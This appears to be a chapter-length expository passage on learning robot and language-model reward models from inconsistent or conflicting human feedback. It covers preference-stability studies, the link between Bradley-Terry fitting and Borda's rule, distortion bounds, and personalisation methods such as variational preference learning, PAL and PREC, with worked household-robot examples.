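*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined how people respond when asked the same question repeatedly. Participants chose online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. The researchers repeated six pairs, reordering the patients and their details so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

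In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They departed from their own usual choice less than 1% of the time on the three pairs with an obvious answer, but 12–14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these figures suggest. If someone picks one patient nine times and the other once, 10% of her answers depart from her usual choice, but 20% of the possible pairs of her answers conflict. The published averages and standard deviations imply that when the same person answered a controversial question twice, the two answers conflicted about 20% of the time. Answers from two different people conflicted between 40% and 50% of the time. Roughly two fifths of the disagreement in these answers therefore came from people contradicting themselves, and the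 rest came from stable differences between people.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. Participants were less consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues note that this makes people's preferences harder to learn, because close calls reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

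A follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found signs of real change as well as noise among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, their answers to repeated questions were unstable 6–20% of the time, and more so when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models for the same person differed more when the sessions were further apart. Random noise alone would have made sessions one day apart differ as much as sessions a week apart, so some participants' priorities had probably shifted.

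Some participants had begun to consider fewer facts about the patients. They may have thought the problem through and decided what mattered, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from careful thought and ignore those that come from tiredness, but it can't tell them apart from choices alone. A robot could remind the person of their earlier answer and ask whether they stand by that one or the new one.

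These rates may not apply to housework. The participants had no personal stake in the kidney decisions, and about two thirds of those who passed the attention checks in the follow-up dropped out before a third session. People may be more consistent about their own dinner table because they live with the results, or less consistent because little is at stake.

### What one answer per person cannot show

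Developers who train a reward model often have only one answer from each person, or don't record who gave which answer, so they can't check whether each person answers consistently. Suppose a company with this kind of data asks many people whether a robot should speak up about the allergy or keep quiet, and the answers split evenly. The company can't tell whether everyone was indifferent and picked at random, or half strongly wanted the robot to speak up and the other half strongly wanted silence.

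If the company gets only one answer from each randomly chosen person, it cannot tell the indifferent population from the divided one. In both, each answer is "speak up" with probability ½, independently of the others, so any particular list of n answers has probability (½)ⁿ, and neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm can help. The difference matters because the indifferent population would accept either choice, while either choice would upset half of the divided one.

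If the company asks everyone the same question twice, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time and committed people never do. Ten indifferent people would all repeat their answers only once in 1,024 attempts. More generally, suppose each person has some probability of answering "speak up", with mean μ and variance v across the population. Then

P(a person's two answers conflict) = 2(μ − μ² − v)

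One answer per person reveals only μ, and estimating v takes a second answer from each person. When μ is ½, the conflict rate is 50% if everyone is indifferent (v = 0) and zero if people are divided between two consistent preferences (v = ¼, its largest possible value). The controversial kidney questions, with a rate of about 20%, are closer to the divided case. The formula holds only if a person's two answers are independent apart from the preference behind them. If people remember and repeat their first answer, an indifferent population will look divided.

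Asking each person two different questions can reveal even more. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's approval of an option is a weighted sum of its features. A person's weights can then be drawn as an arrow whose direction shows what they care about. Suppose the two features are whether the robot speaks up and whether music is playing. In a divided population, half the arrows point straight towards the robot speaking up, half point towards it staying silent, and nobody cares about the music. In a mixed population, the arrows point evenly in all directions, so many people care more about the music than about whether the robot speaks up.

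Every question that involves the warning splits both populations evenly, because each arrow has an opposite. Now the company asks everyone two questions:

- Should the robot speak up or keep quiet, with the music unchanged?
- Should it speak up and turn the music off, or keep quiet and leave the music on?

In the divided population, everyone who chooses speaking up in one question also chooses it in the other. In the mixed population, a quarter of people choose it in only one, because the questions correspond to directions 45 degrees apart and 45/180 is ¼. Answers to each question still split evenly, so the company can tell the populations apart only if it knows which answers came from the same person.

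Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, varied across a large population, are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per person is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong. One ordinary comparison per person can identify the option with the highest average approval, but not how unevenly that approval is distributed. The proofs assume that a weighted sum of known features captures what people want, and that the company can ask about trade-offs in any proportion. They also assume that everyone's vector of weights has the same length, so the model cannot represent someone who cares little about everything. The method recovers the distribution of preferences in a population, not the weights of a particular person.

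Asking people to pick the best of three options is another way to tell disagreement from indifference. Suppose half of people rank speaking up first, a quiet word to the host second and silence last, while the other half have the reverse order. If the company asks them to choose between any two of these options, they split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. But if it offers all three at once, the divided group never picks the quiet word, while indifferent people pick it a third of the time.

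*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a general version of the problem for a model in which people's scores for options follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices are not enough to determine how the scores are correlated, for instance whether people who like speaking up tend to dislike silence. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three choices identify essentially the whole model under suitable structural conditions. But even these choices cannot distinguish variation between people from variation within them. If every person switched at random between the two rankings from day to day, the answers would look the same as in the divided population, so ruling this out requires asking the same people again.

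### Storing conflicting evidence about a norm

A robot also needs to record when it lacks evidence. If it stores a single probability that talking during dinner is acceptable, 0.5 could mean that nobody has told it anything or that twenty people have and they disagree. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle instead use an interval from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence. The lower end, called belief, is the strength of the evidence for the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

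After each observation, the robot moves both ends towards the new evidence:

new value = (1 − w) × old value + w × evidence

Here w is the weight of the observation. In a simplified case, a clear "yes" counts as 1 for both ends of the interval and a clear "no" as 0. With w at ¼, one "yes" changes the interval from 0–1 to 0.25–1, and a "no" after that changes it to about 0.19–0.75. If the answers keep alternating, after twenty answers the interval is less than 0.01 wide and lies near 0.43, slightly below the middle because the last answer was a "no". If the interval is wide, the robot should gather more evidence. If it is narrow and near the middle, more answers of the same kind won't help, and the robot should look for hidden context or record that people disagree.

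Sarathy and colleagues tested the method with simulated agents that learned from people's judgements of what is allowed in a library and a boardroom. Only 42% of people thought talking was allowed in the library, while everyone thought it was allowed in the boardroom. An agent that always knew where it was ended with an interval of 0.27–0.64 for talking in the library. Another agent was unsure of its location near the boardroom door, so it counted some boardroom evidence towards the library. This made it more certain but wrong, with a narrower interval of 0.57–0.78 that excludes the true figure of 0.42.

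Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, put a version of the method on a Pepper robot and took it to ten places on a university campus. At each one, the robot asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do, and an experimenter typed the answers. In one library, the experimenter answered that it must not talk quietly, and the robot stored this as an interval of 0–0, which means it was completely certain after a single answer. In another library, the answer was yes, and the interval became 0–0.5. A more cautious robot would have started from 0–1 and allowed for a mistake in the first answer.

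Even a better-calibrated interval would not show why the answers differed. The two libraries may have different rules, in which case the robot should keep a separate interval for each, or the experimenter may have changed their mind. If the robot stored every answer with its place, time and speaker, it could go back and ask why the answers differed.

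## What one reward model does with conflicting feedback

Developers often pool everyone's answers without names and use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit one score to each option. When the raters want different things, the fitted scores follow a voting rule more than two hundred years old.

Suppose a company describes the allergy dinner to raters and asks them to compare the robot's three possible actions, two at a time. Of every 100 raters, 60 worry most about an allergic reaction. They rank interrupting first, telling the host second, and staying silent last. The other 40, who care more about the guest's privacy, rank telling the host first, staying silent second, and interrupting last. Everyone answers carefully and consistently, so none of the disagreement comes from error.

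Under the Borda voting rule, an option's score is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

- Interrupting scores 0.60, because 60% prefer it to telling the host and 60% prefer it to doing nothing.
- Telling the host scores 0.70. Only 40% prefer it to interrupting, but everybody prefers it to doing nothing.
- Doing nothing scores 0.20, since 40% prefer it to interrupting and nobody prefers it to telling the host.

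A reward model fitted to these answers also ranks telling the host highest. A robot that follows it will tell the host, although 60% of the raters would rather it interrupted.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

The proof is short. Write P(a, c) for the share of people who prefer a to c, and g(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so that the model predicts a share of g(r(a) − r(c)). If the training program raises r(a) slightly, the average penalty for comparisons between a and c changes at the rate g(r(a) − r(c)) − P(a, c), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. Where the total penalty is lowest, these differences must cancel out for every option a:

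Σ g(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a, c), summing over every option c other than a

The right-hand side is a's Borda score multiplied by the number of other options. Adding ½ to both sides supplies the missing term for a itself, since g(0) = ½. The left-hand side is then f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of g(t − r(c)) over all options c, including a. Because f is the same for every option and always increases with t, one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

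The theorem assumes that there are unlimited answers, that each pair is compared equally often, and that training can set each option's score freely. It covers people who disagree because it does not assume that the Bradley-Terry formula describes how anybody chooses.

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition in the proof to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the data followed the formula. Lowell Anderson and others stated the link with Borda's rule in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to learning from human feedback.

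For the dinner, solving the equations gives telling the host a reward 0.31 higher than interrupting, and doing nothing a reward 1.24 lower than interrupting. The table compares the model's predictions with what the raters want.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first action | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting or telling the host | 60% | 42% |
| Interrupting or doing nothing | 60% | 78% |
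| Telling the host or doing nothing | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, and the first also gets the majority wrong. More data would not help, because no set of three scores can produce all three percentages. If a robot starts with the three actions equally likely and uses the softer rule for turning scores into actions, it tells the host 51% of the time at β = 1 and 82% at β = 5.

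### Fault or fair compromise

None of the raters ranks telling the host last, but 40% rank interrupting last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable options over those that a narrower majority strongly backs. That bias seems sensible at a dinner where nobody can take back an announcement. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness, because an option that many people love and many hate will lose to one that everybody finds tolerable.

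Which side is right depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't show. Suppose the majority value interrupting at 1, telling the host at 0.9 and silence at 0, while the minority value telling the host at 1, silence at 0.5 and interrupting at 0. Telling the host then has an average value of 0.94 and interrupting only 0.60, so the compromise is clearly better. Now suppose the majority expect a flustered host to forget the warning, so they value interrupting at 1, telling the host at 0.1 and silence at 0, while the minority value telling the host at 1, silence at 0.9 and interrupting at 0.8. Interrupting now averages 0.92 and telling the host 0.46. The raters would give the same answers in both cases, so the robot would do the same thing.

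The second case also shows that majorities outvoting minorities is not the only problem. The majority favours the option with the higher average value in every comparison, but the fitted reward still ranks the wrong option first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

Small decisions about the data can also change the winner. If the company leaves "do nothing" off the list, interrupting beats telling the host by 60 to 40, even though nobody wanted the option that was removed. Borda's rule is not the only one with this problem. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that if any rule for combining rankings always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, a third option will sometimes affect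 how it orders the other two. The paper also gives an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known voting rules each elect a different winner.

Some developers try to remove noise by replacing the raters' answers to each question with the majority's answer before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Interrupting wins both of its contests, so the robot's behaviour at the table reverses and it would now interrupt.

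Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer silence to telling the host, the score for telling the host would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and interrupting would win. Interrupting would win even if only a little more than a third of that group did this. Such tactics sometimes work under every reasonable voting rule, and a family that has lived with a robot for a year may well discover them.

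### Minorities with a lot at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" broadly to mean information that affects people's answers but that the reward model never receives, including who is answering. The model still has to give each option one score, and they proved that it combines the conflicting values by Borda's rule.

One example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and mentioning the grant lowers the response's usefulness by 1 point for each of them but raises it by 20 points for each low-income student. Mentioning the grant then raises average usefulness by 3.2 points per student (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of comparisons favor the response without it,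 so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

The reason is that Borda's rule uses only an option's place in each person's own ranking. If two guests both rank the announcement last, their rankings count the same, even if it would humiliate one and the other finds it slightly awkward. In a synthetic test with many options, Siththaranjan and colleagues made some options worth either a great deal or nothing, depending on a hidden variable. An option worth 1.8 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.9, but its Borda score in this test is 0.5, the same as that of an option always worth 0.4. Their standard model learned scores that closely followed Borda's rule and departed from the averages.

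Borda's rule can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the rule gives a fanatic no more votes than anyone else. But it treats a fanatic and a person with an allergy the same way, and a robot needs to tell them apart.

The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average value when people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, provided that distribution is not too unusual. These conditions may roughly hold if everybody differs a little about which of five shelves the cups should go on. They don't hold at the dinner, where people differ far more about interrupting than about telling the host. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited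 data.

### A range of scores instead of one

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option and predicts that a will beat b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

This formula, which gave the chance that an American would rate an action higher than a Chinese participant would, can match all three percentages at the dinner almost exactly. Telling the host gets a narrow range just above that of doing nothing, and interrupting gets a very wide range with the highest mean. A robot that picks the action with the highest mean will interrupt, while a cautious robot that judges each action by the low end of its range will tell the host. The designers therefore have to choose explicitly how cautious the robot should be.

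Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of chatbot answers in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They did not tell the model which half a comparison came from. When they trained it on one half alone, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they trained it on both halves, the text explained only 53%, which showed that the ratings also depended on information missing from the model's input.

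They then gave the models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A version of the new method that judged each answer by the lowest 1% of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on using the lowest scores. When the same model used average scores instead, it rated the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did.

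A wide range would be a useful signal for a robot to stop and ask, but it would not show whom to ask, or whether people disagree with one another or individuals are inconsistent. Extreme caution also gives a small group something close to a veto, which is more appropriate when the risk is an allergic reaction than when people disagree about music.

### Near-duplicate options

Conitzer and colleagues use another dinner example to show how listing near-copies of one option can distort a vote. In a group choosing a restaurant, 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them, with 26% each. The group then goes to the Indian restaurant if the option with the most first choices wins.

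Borda's rule has the same weakness in another form. Suppose the company lists four ways for the robot to tell the host, from the left or the right and before or after it puts down a dish, and raters don't care which it uses. Three of each version's five comparisons are now with the other versions, and raters split evenly on those. Each version's score drops to (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58. Interrupting still scores 0.60, so it now wins even though no rater has changed their mind.

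Robots are likely to meet this problem often, because movement is continuous and a planner can produce dozens of slightly different paths to the same chair. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia and others, who weight each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closer to it than to any other. Near-copies then share their weight, so adding another hardly changes the scores. Somebody still has to define closeness, which is awkward for a robot because two paths can be a centimetre apart and only one of them knocks over a glass.

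### Reversing a unanimous preference

So far, each option has had its own score. A real robot has to score actions it has never seen, so it computes each score from features such as speed and noise, using the same few weights for every action. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that Luise Ge and others proved in 2024 about models whose score is a weighted sum of features. Under the usual training penalties, including the Bradley-Terry one, the fitted model can rank one option above another even when everybody in the population prefers the second.

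A robot that clears plates shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of raters want it to work fast, 30% want it to work slowly, and everyone would like less noise, though they care more about speed. The company asks about two pairs of actions:

- One action is 1 unit faster than the other and 1 unit noisier. The 70% choose it.
- One action is 3 units slower than the other and 1 unit noisier. The 30% choose it.

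The model predicts a 70% share when the score difference is 0.85 and a 30% share when it is −0.85. The only weights that give both are about +0.42 for speed and +0.42 for noise, since 0.42 + 0.42 is 0.85 and −3 × 0.42 + 0.42 is −0.85, allowing for rounding. The fitted model therefore treats noise as good, because a speed difference three times as large swayed no more raters, and noise was the only other feature that could account for this.

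Suppose the company now adds an equal number of comparisons between two equally fast actions, one of them 0.1 units quieter, and every rater picks the quieter one. The weight on noise falls only to +0.28, because the actions differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds little to the model's training loss.

Large neural networks are more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but Halpern and colleagues note that later work found the same failure in richer models. A robot that learns a handful of weights from a few dozen corrections is probably more vulnerable to this failure than a language model. The failure can't occur when each option's score can be set independently, because an option that everybody prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

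### How much can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the result can be for people on average. They define distortion as the best average value any policy could achieve divided by the average the training method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would mean the method matches the best policy for every population. In the second version of the dinner, interrupting was worth 0.92 and telling the host 0.46, so choosing to tell the host gives a ratio of 2.

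In their model, each person gives every option a value u between 0 and 1 and picks a over b with probability g(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. At η = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, they pick the option they value more 62% of the time.

If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

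(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. For some population, then, even the best method would deliver only about 40% of the average value that was possible. Borda's rule does worse. For large η its distortion is at least about η, twice the unavoidable amount, and at most some multiple of η². A rule that chooses by lottery matches the lower limit. Asking each person more questions does not lower that limit for standard training, which ignores who gave which answer.

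These bounds grow with η, so the more reliably people choose, the less we can learn from their choices about how much they care. If everybody always picked the option they valued more, weak and strong preferences would produce identical choices. Inconsistency makes individual answers hard to interpret, but it also provides some information about how strongly people feel.

Gölz and colleagues find a much larger gap when the trained policy has to stay close to the one it started from, as developers usually require. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with η, and it can be unlimited for some ways of pairing options for comparison. This would apply to robots that begin with a pretrained policy. All these figures are for the worst possible population, and an ordinary household may lose far less.

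### Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used language models to test how much the treatment of disagreement matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

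The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small language models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model instead of to a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score from the untrained models.

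| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating of each response | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more training data, because majority voting left only one label per response. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since averaging also left one label per response and did almost as well as keeping all the ratings.

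Majority voting was barely better than listening to one rater. Three raters using a five-point scale will often give three different answers, and Ali and colleagues broke these ties at random. Averaging keeps some of the information about how strongly people judged. In a related test, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on the same ratings collapsed into two categories. Both results suggest that developers lose useful information when they discard the strength of people's judgments.

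Ali and colleagues did not test whether their training served people in the minority better. They measured success only by GPT-4o-mini's judgments of toxicity, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. Every version of the training also produced a single model for everyone.

Rating text is very different from living with a robot. Each rater judged only a few pieces of text and never had to live with the result. A household has perhaps four people who give feedback repeatedly, often about actions that affect them all, and a robot cannot average interrupting with staying silent. The warning against reducing several graded judgements to a single yes or no is the part most likely to apply to robots.

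### The case for one standard

A single reward model still has advantages. Engineers can test it on a thousand household scenes before the robot ships, and if it fails, they can reproduce the failure and correct it for every customer at once. With a different model in each home, they would have to test many new combinations. Visitors also benefit, because if they know how the robot behaves in one house, they know what to expect next door.

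It also makes good use of scarce feedback. In the earlier example about personal distance, a robot that treated everyone alike would typically be off by 0.3 m, while one that relied entirely on a single signal from each person would typically be off by 0.4 m. The robot that adapted to individuals would therefore serve people worse until it had a second signal from each of them.

Conitzer and colleagues, who want AI systems to take disagreement more seriously, list drawbacks of building separate systems for different groups. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and may not fit the way a society is organised. They may also have to interact while pursuing different goals. Robots trained for different groups could easily meet in the same corridor or kitchen.

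The main argument for using one reward model is that people often agree. Li and colleagues' American and Chinese participants, for example, agreed on average about the best way to handle the allergy. Halpern and colleagues note that the standard method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. For rules such as keeping hot pans away from children, a household needs a model that averages out stray answers, and personal variations would mostly add risk. The argument is much weaker for how long to leave the plates on the table, because people keep giving different answers and a robot could learn each household's habits without imposing them on other households.

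## Learning separate models for individuals and groups

Personalisation means fitting a robot's behaviour to one person or household instead of to the whole population. For example, a robot could learn when each household likes its plates cleared. Developers can train one reward model for everybody, one for each person, or something in between, such as a group model shared by people whose feedback is similar, whatever their nationality.

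A single model for everybody ignores real differences between people. A separate model for each person learns only from that person's answers, so a few mistaken answers can make it inaccurate. Suppose the people in the earlier example about personal distance fall into two equally large groups, one averaging 0.92 m and the other 1.48 m, with a spread of only 0.1 m within each group. As before, the overall spread is 0.3 m and each signal has an error of about 0.4 m.

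The table shows the typical error of three robots. The first always uses the overall average. The second picks the group whose average is closer to the person's signals and uses that average. The third averages the person's own signals.

| Signals from the person | One model for all | Group model | Individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.28 m | 0.40 m |
| 4 | 0.30 m | 0.18 m | 0.20 m |
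| 9 | 0.30 m | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| 16 | 0.30 m | 0.11 m | 0.10 m |

After one signal, the group model barely helps, because the robot puts about a quarter of people in the wrong group. By the ninth signal, the individual model has caught up. The robot can combine the two by using the group's average as its starting guess about a person, just as it would use a cultural prior. Learning a whole reward model takes far more information than learning one distance, so an individual model would normally need many more than nine signals to catch up.

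### A code for each person

Developers can also train one network for everybody and give it a short code, a list of numbers, for each user. The network receives the code along with a description of the robot's action, so it can score the same action differently for different people. Training adjusts the codes together with the rest of the network. Naihao Deng and others used this idea in 2023 to predict how individual annotators would label text. The approach's weakness is that a new user has no code until somebody trains one.

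Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, removed that step. Their method uses a second network, an encoder, to work out the code from a few of the person's comparisons. The code z is a hidden variable that stands for whatever makes this person's preferences different. The encoder gives a normal distribution for z instead of a single value, so the robot also knows how unsure it is. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

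P(this person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a, z) − r(b, z))))

Training penalises wrong predictions. An extra penalty keeps each person's distribution close to a standard one unless their answers give good reason to move it. When the robot meets a new user, it asks a few questions, computes z and acts on it without retraining. In principle, this avoids Liu Shaoshan's objection that nobody can train a separate system for every household. It also goes further than distributional preference learning, which gives each action a range of scores but doesn't identify where in that range a particular person falls.

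Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scores could have very different scales for different users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. They therefore replaced each score with the probability that the person would prefer the option to another one, averaged over the alternatives. This average is the person's own Borda score and always lies between 0 and 1.

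The experiments used simulated users and robots. In one task, a robot arm had to put a box in whichever of two places the user preferred. In another, a mobile robot had five possible places to put a bowl. Ordinary reward models averaged the users' preferences and often sent the robot to the wrong place, while the new method usually found the right one. When the robot chose the questions that would reveal most about z, it did equally well with half as many questions.

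To test their method on text, Poddar and colleagues invented two types of user, one who judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and one who judged them by honesty, and kept mostly the comparisons on which the two disagreed. With the small language model GPT-2, an ordinary reward model predicted 50% of choices correctly and their method predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%, so the advantage shrank from 25 percentage points to 8.

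### Mixtures of prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. It builds on the ideal point model, an old model from psychology that places every option on a map, gives each person a favourite spot, and predicts that the person will choose whichever of two options is nearer to that spot. In PAL, a person's favourite spot is a weighted average of the prototypes' spots, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

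Suppose one prototype wants the plates cleared at once and the other wants them cleared after 20 minutes. Someone with a weight of 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second would ideally have them cleared after 14 minutes. She prefers 10 minutes to 20, because 10 is four minutes from her ideal and 20 is six. But no mixture of these prototypes can describe someone who wants the plates left for an hour. A real system uses a map with many dimensions and learns both the map and the prototypes from people's comparisons.

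For a new user, the system keeps the map and the prototypes and learns only the weights. With five prototypes, it has only four independent numbers to learn, so a few answers can be enough. The 2025 version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) reports results on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PAL was 1.7% more accurate than the best earlier method for people in the training data and 36% more accurate for new people. These figures are for text, not robots. The 2024 version warns that raters often have to follow rigid guidelines, which remove much of the disagreement that personalisation is meant to capture.

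### Reward models built from a conversation

All these methods assume that people already know what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) doubt this for unfamiliar situations and use a conversation to help people work out their preferences. A person names a value, such as respect, and comments on a few contrasting examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model generates features the person may be judging by and others to consider. The person replies, then comments on the example for which the system's prediction is least certain. The language model then serves as the reward model, using the whole conversation to classify each new piece of behaviour as respectful or not in this person's sense.

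In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent on a small grid was picking apples respectfully while other agents owned some of the orchards. They used 12 criteria between them, and only two people used exactly the same set. The conversations took 16 minutes on average, and the resulting reward models were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective part. Small neural networks, each trained on 30 labels from one person, also reached 59%. A network trained on everybody's labels reached only 48%, no better than guessing, although it had 21 times as much data.

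The second study, with nine people, used dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the conversation was less useful than in the first. It raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but small networks trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79%, and a network trained on everybody's labels reached 77%. On the harder task of learning from pictures of the dilemmas, the shared network still reached 77%, while the individual ones fell to 67%. Participants agreed more about the car than about respect, and eight of the nine considered both casualties and traffic law. Personalisation therefore seems most worthwhile when people disagree a lot and the task is simple enough to learn from one person's answers. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current language model would probably get more out of the same conversations.

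Several people changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and they may well be right, but the suggestions could also have planted ideas that people would drop a week later. The study can't distinguish these explanations because each person took part in only one session. A home robot could ask again on another day to check whether the change lasted.

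### How PREC forms groups

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes preference-based reward clustering (PREC), which learns a separate robot model for each of a few groups of users. Each user labels short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad, and different users label different clips. The developer chooses the number of groups in advance.

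Training starts with the shared encoder, a network that receives the robot's state and action at each moment and learns to predict how the state will change next. In doing so, it learns to summarise movement as a list of 128 numbers. It can learn from everybody's clips, and labelling mistakes can't affect it because it never receives a label. The developers then freeze the encoder so that later training doesn't change it.

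Each group has its own small reward network, which turns the encoder's numbers into a score for each moment of a clip. The clip's score R is the average of these scores, and 1/(1 + exp(−R)) is the predicted probability that a member of the group would label the clip good. These predictions are rough at first, and PREC improves them by alternating between two steps.

In the assignment step, it calculates how well each group's model explains a user's labels:

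P(group k | labels) = ρ_k L_k / Σ ρ_j L_j, summing over all groups j

Here L_k is the product of the probabilities that group k's model gave to the labels the user actually chose, and ρ_k is the probability of that group before any labels arrive. Suppose a user has labelled five clips. The first group's model gave a probability of 0.8 to four of the labels and 0.2 to the fifth, and the second group's model gave 0.4 to the same four and 0.6 to the fifth. The products are

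- 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 for the first group
- 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.0154 for the second group

If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the first has a probability of 0.0819/(0.0819 + 0.0154), or 84%, and PREC assigns the user to it. The starting probabilities matter when there are few labels. If only 10% of users were likely to belong to the first group, its probability after the same five labels would be 37%, and PREC would assign the user to the larger group.

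In the update step, PREC retrains each group's reward network, giving labels from the group's own members a weight of 1 and labels from everybody else a weight of 0.05, which Kim and colleagues call a leak. Without the leak, if a group briefly had only two or three members, its network could fit their mistakes, and PREC could then assign the wrong users to the group in the next round.

Outsiders' labels affect a small group's model much more than a large group's. With 30 users who gave 50 labels each, a group of 15 gets about 5% of its training weight from outsiders, and a group of three gets 31%. The outside data makes the small group's model more stable, but it also shifts the model towards what everyone else wants, which is a problem if the group's members are a minority with unusual needs.

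PREC repeats the two steps eight times. Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed starting probabilities, their measure of overall fit never falls from one step to the next, though the process could still settle on a grouping that isn't the best. PREC then uses each group's reward model to score a set of recorded movements and trains one policy per group on the scored movements, so no robot has to try out bad behaviour on a user.

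### What the PREC simulations found

Kim and colleagues tested PREC entirely in simulation, on four standard walking and running tasks called HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. For each task they created 30 simulated users, each defined by a set of weights on three features. In Hopper and Walker2d the features were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. A user labelled a clip good if the clip's weighted score was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 clips in Hopper and Walker2d, and 100 in the other two tasks. In some runs the researchers added errors that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

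They summarized the users' satisfaction with three measures of welfare, which reflect different ideas of fairness. Utilitarian welfare is the average over all users. Egalitarian welfare here is the average among the worst-off 30%. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which drops sharply if any user's satisfaction is very low. If three users score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.62.

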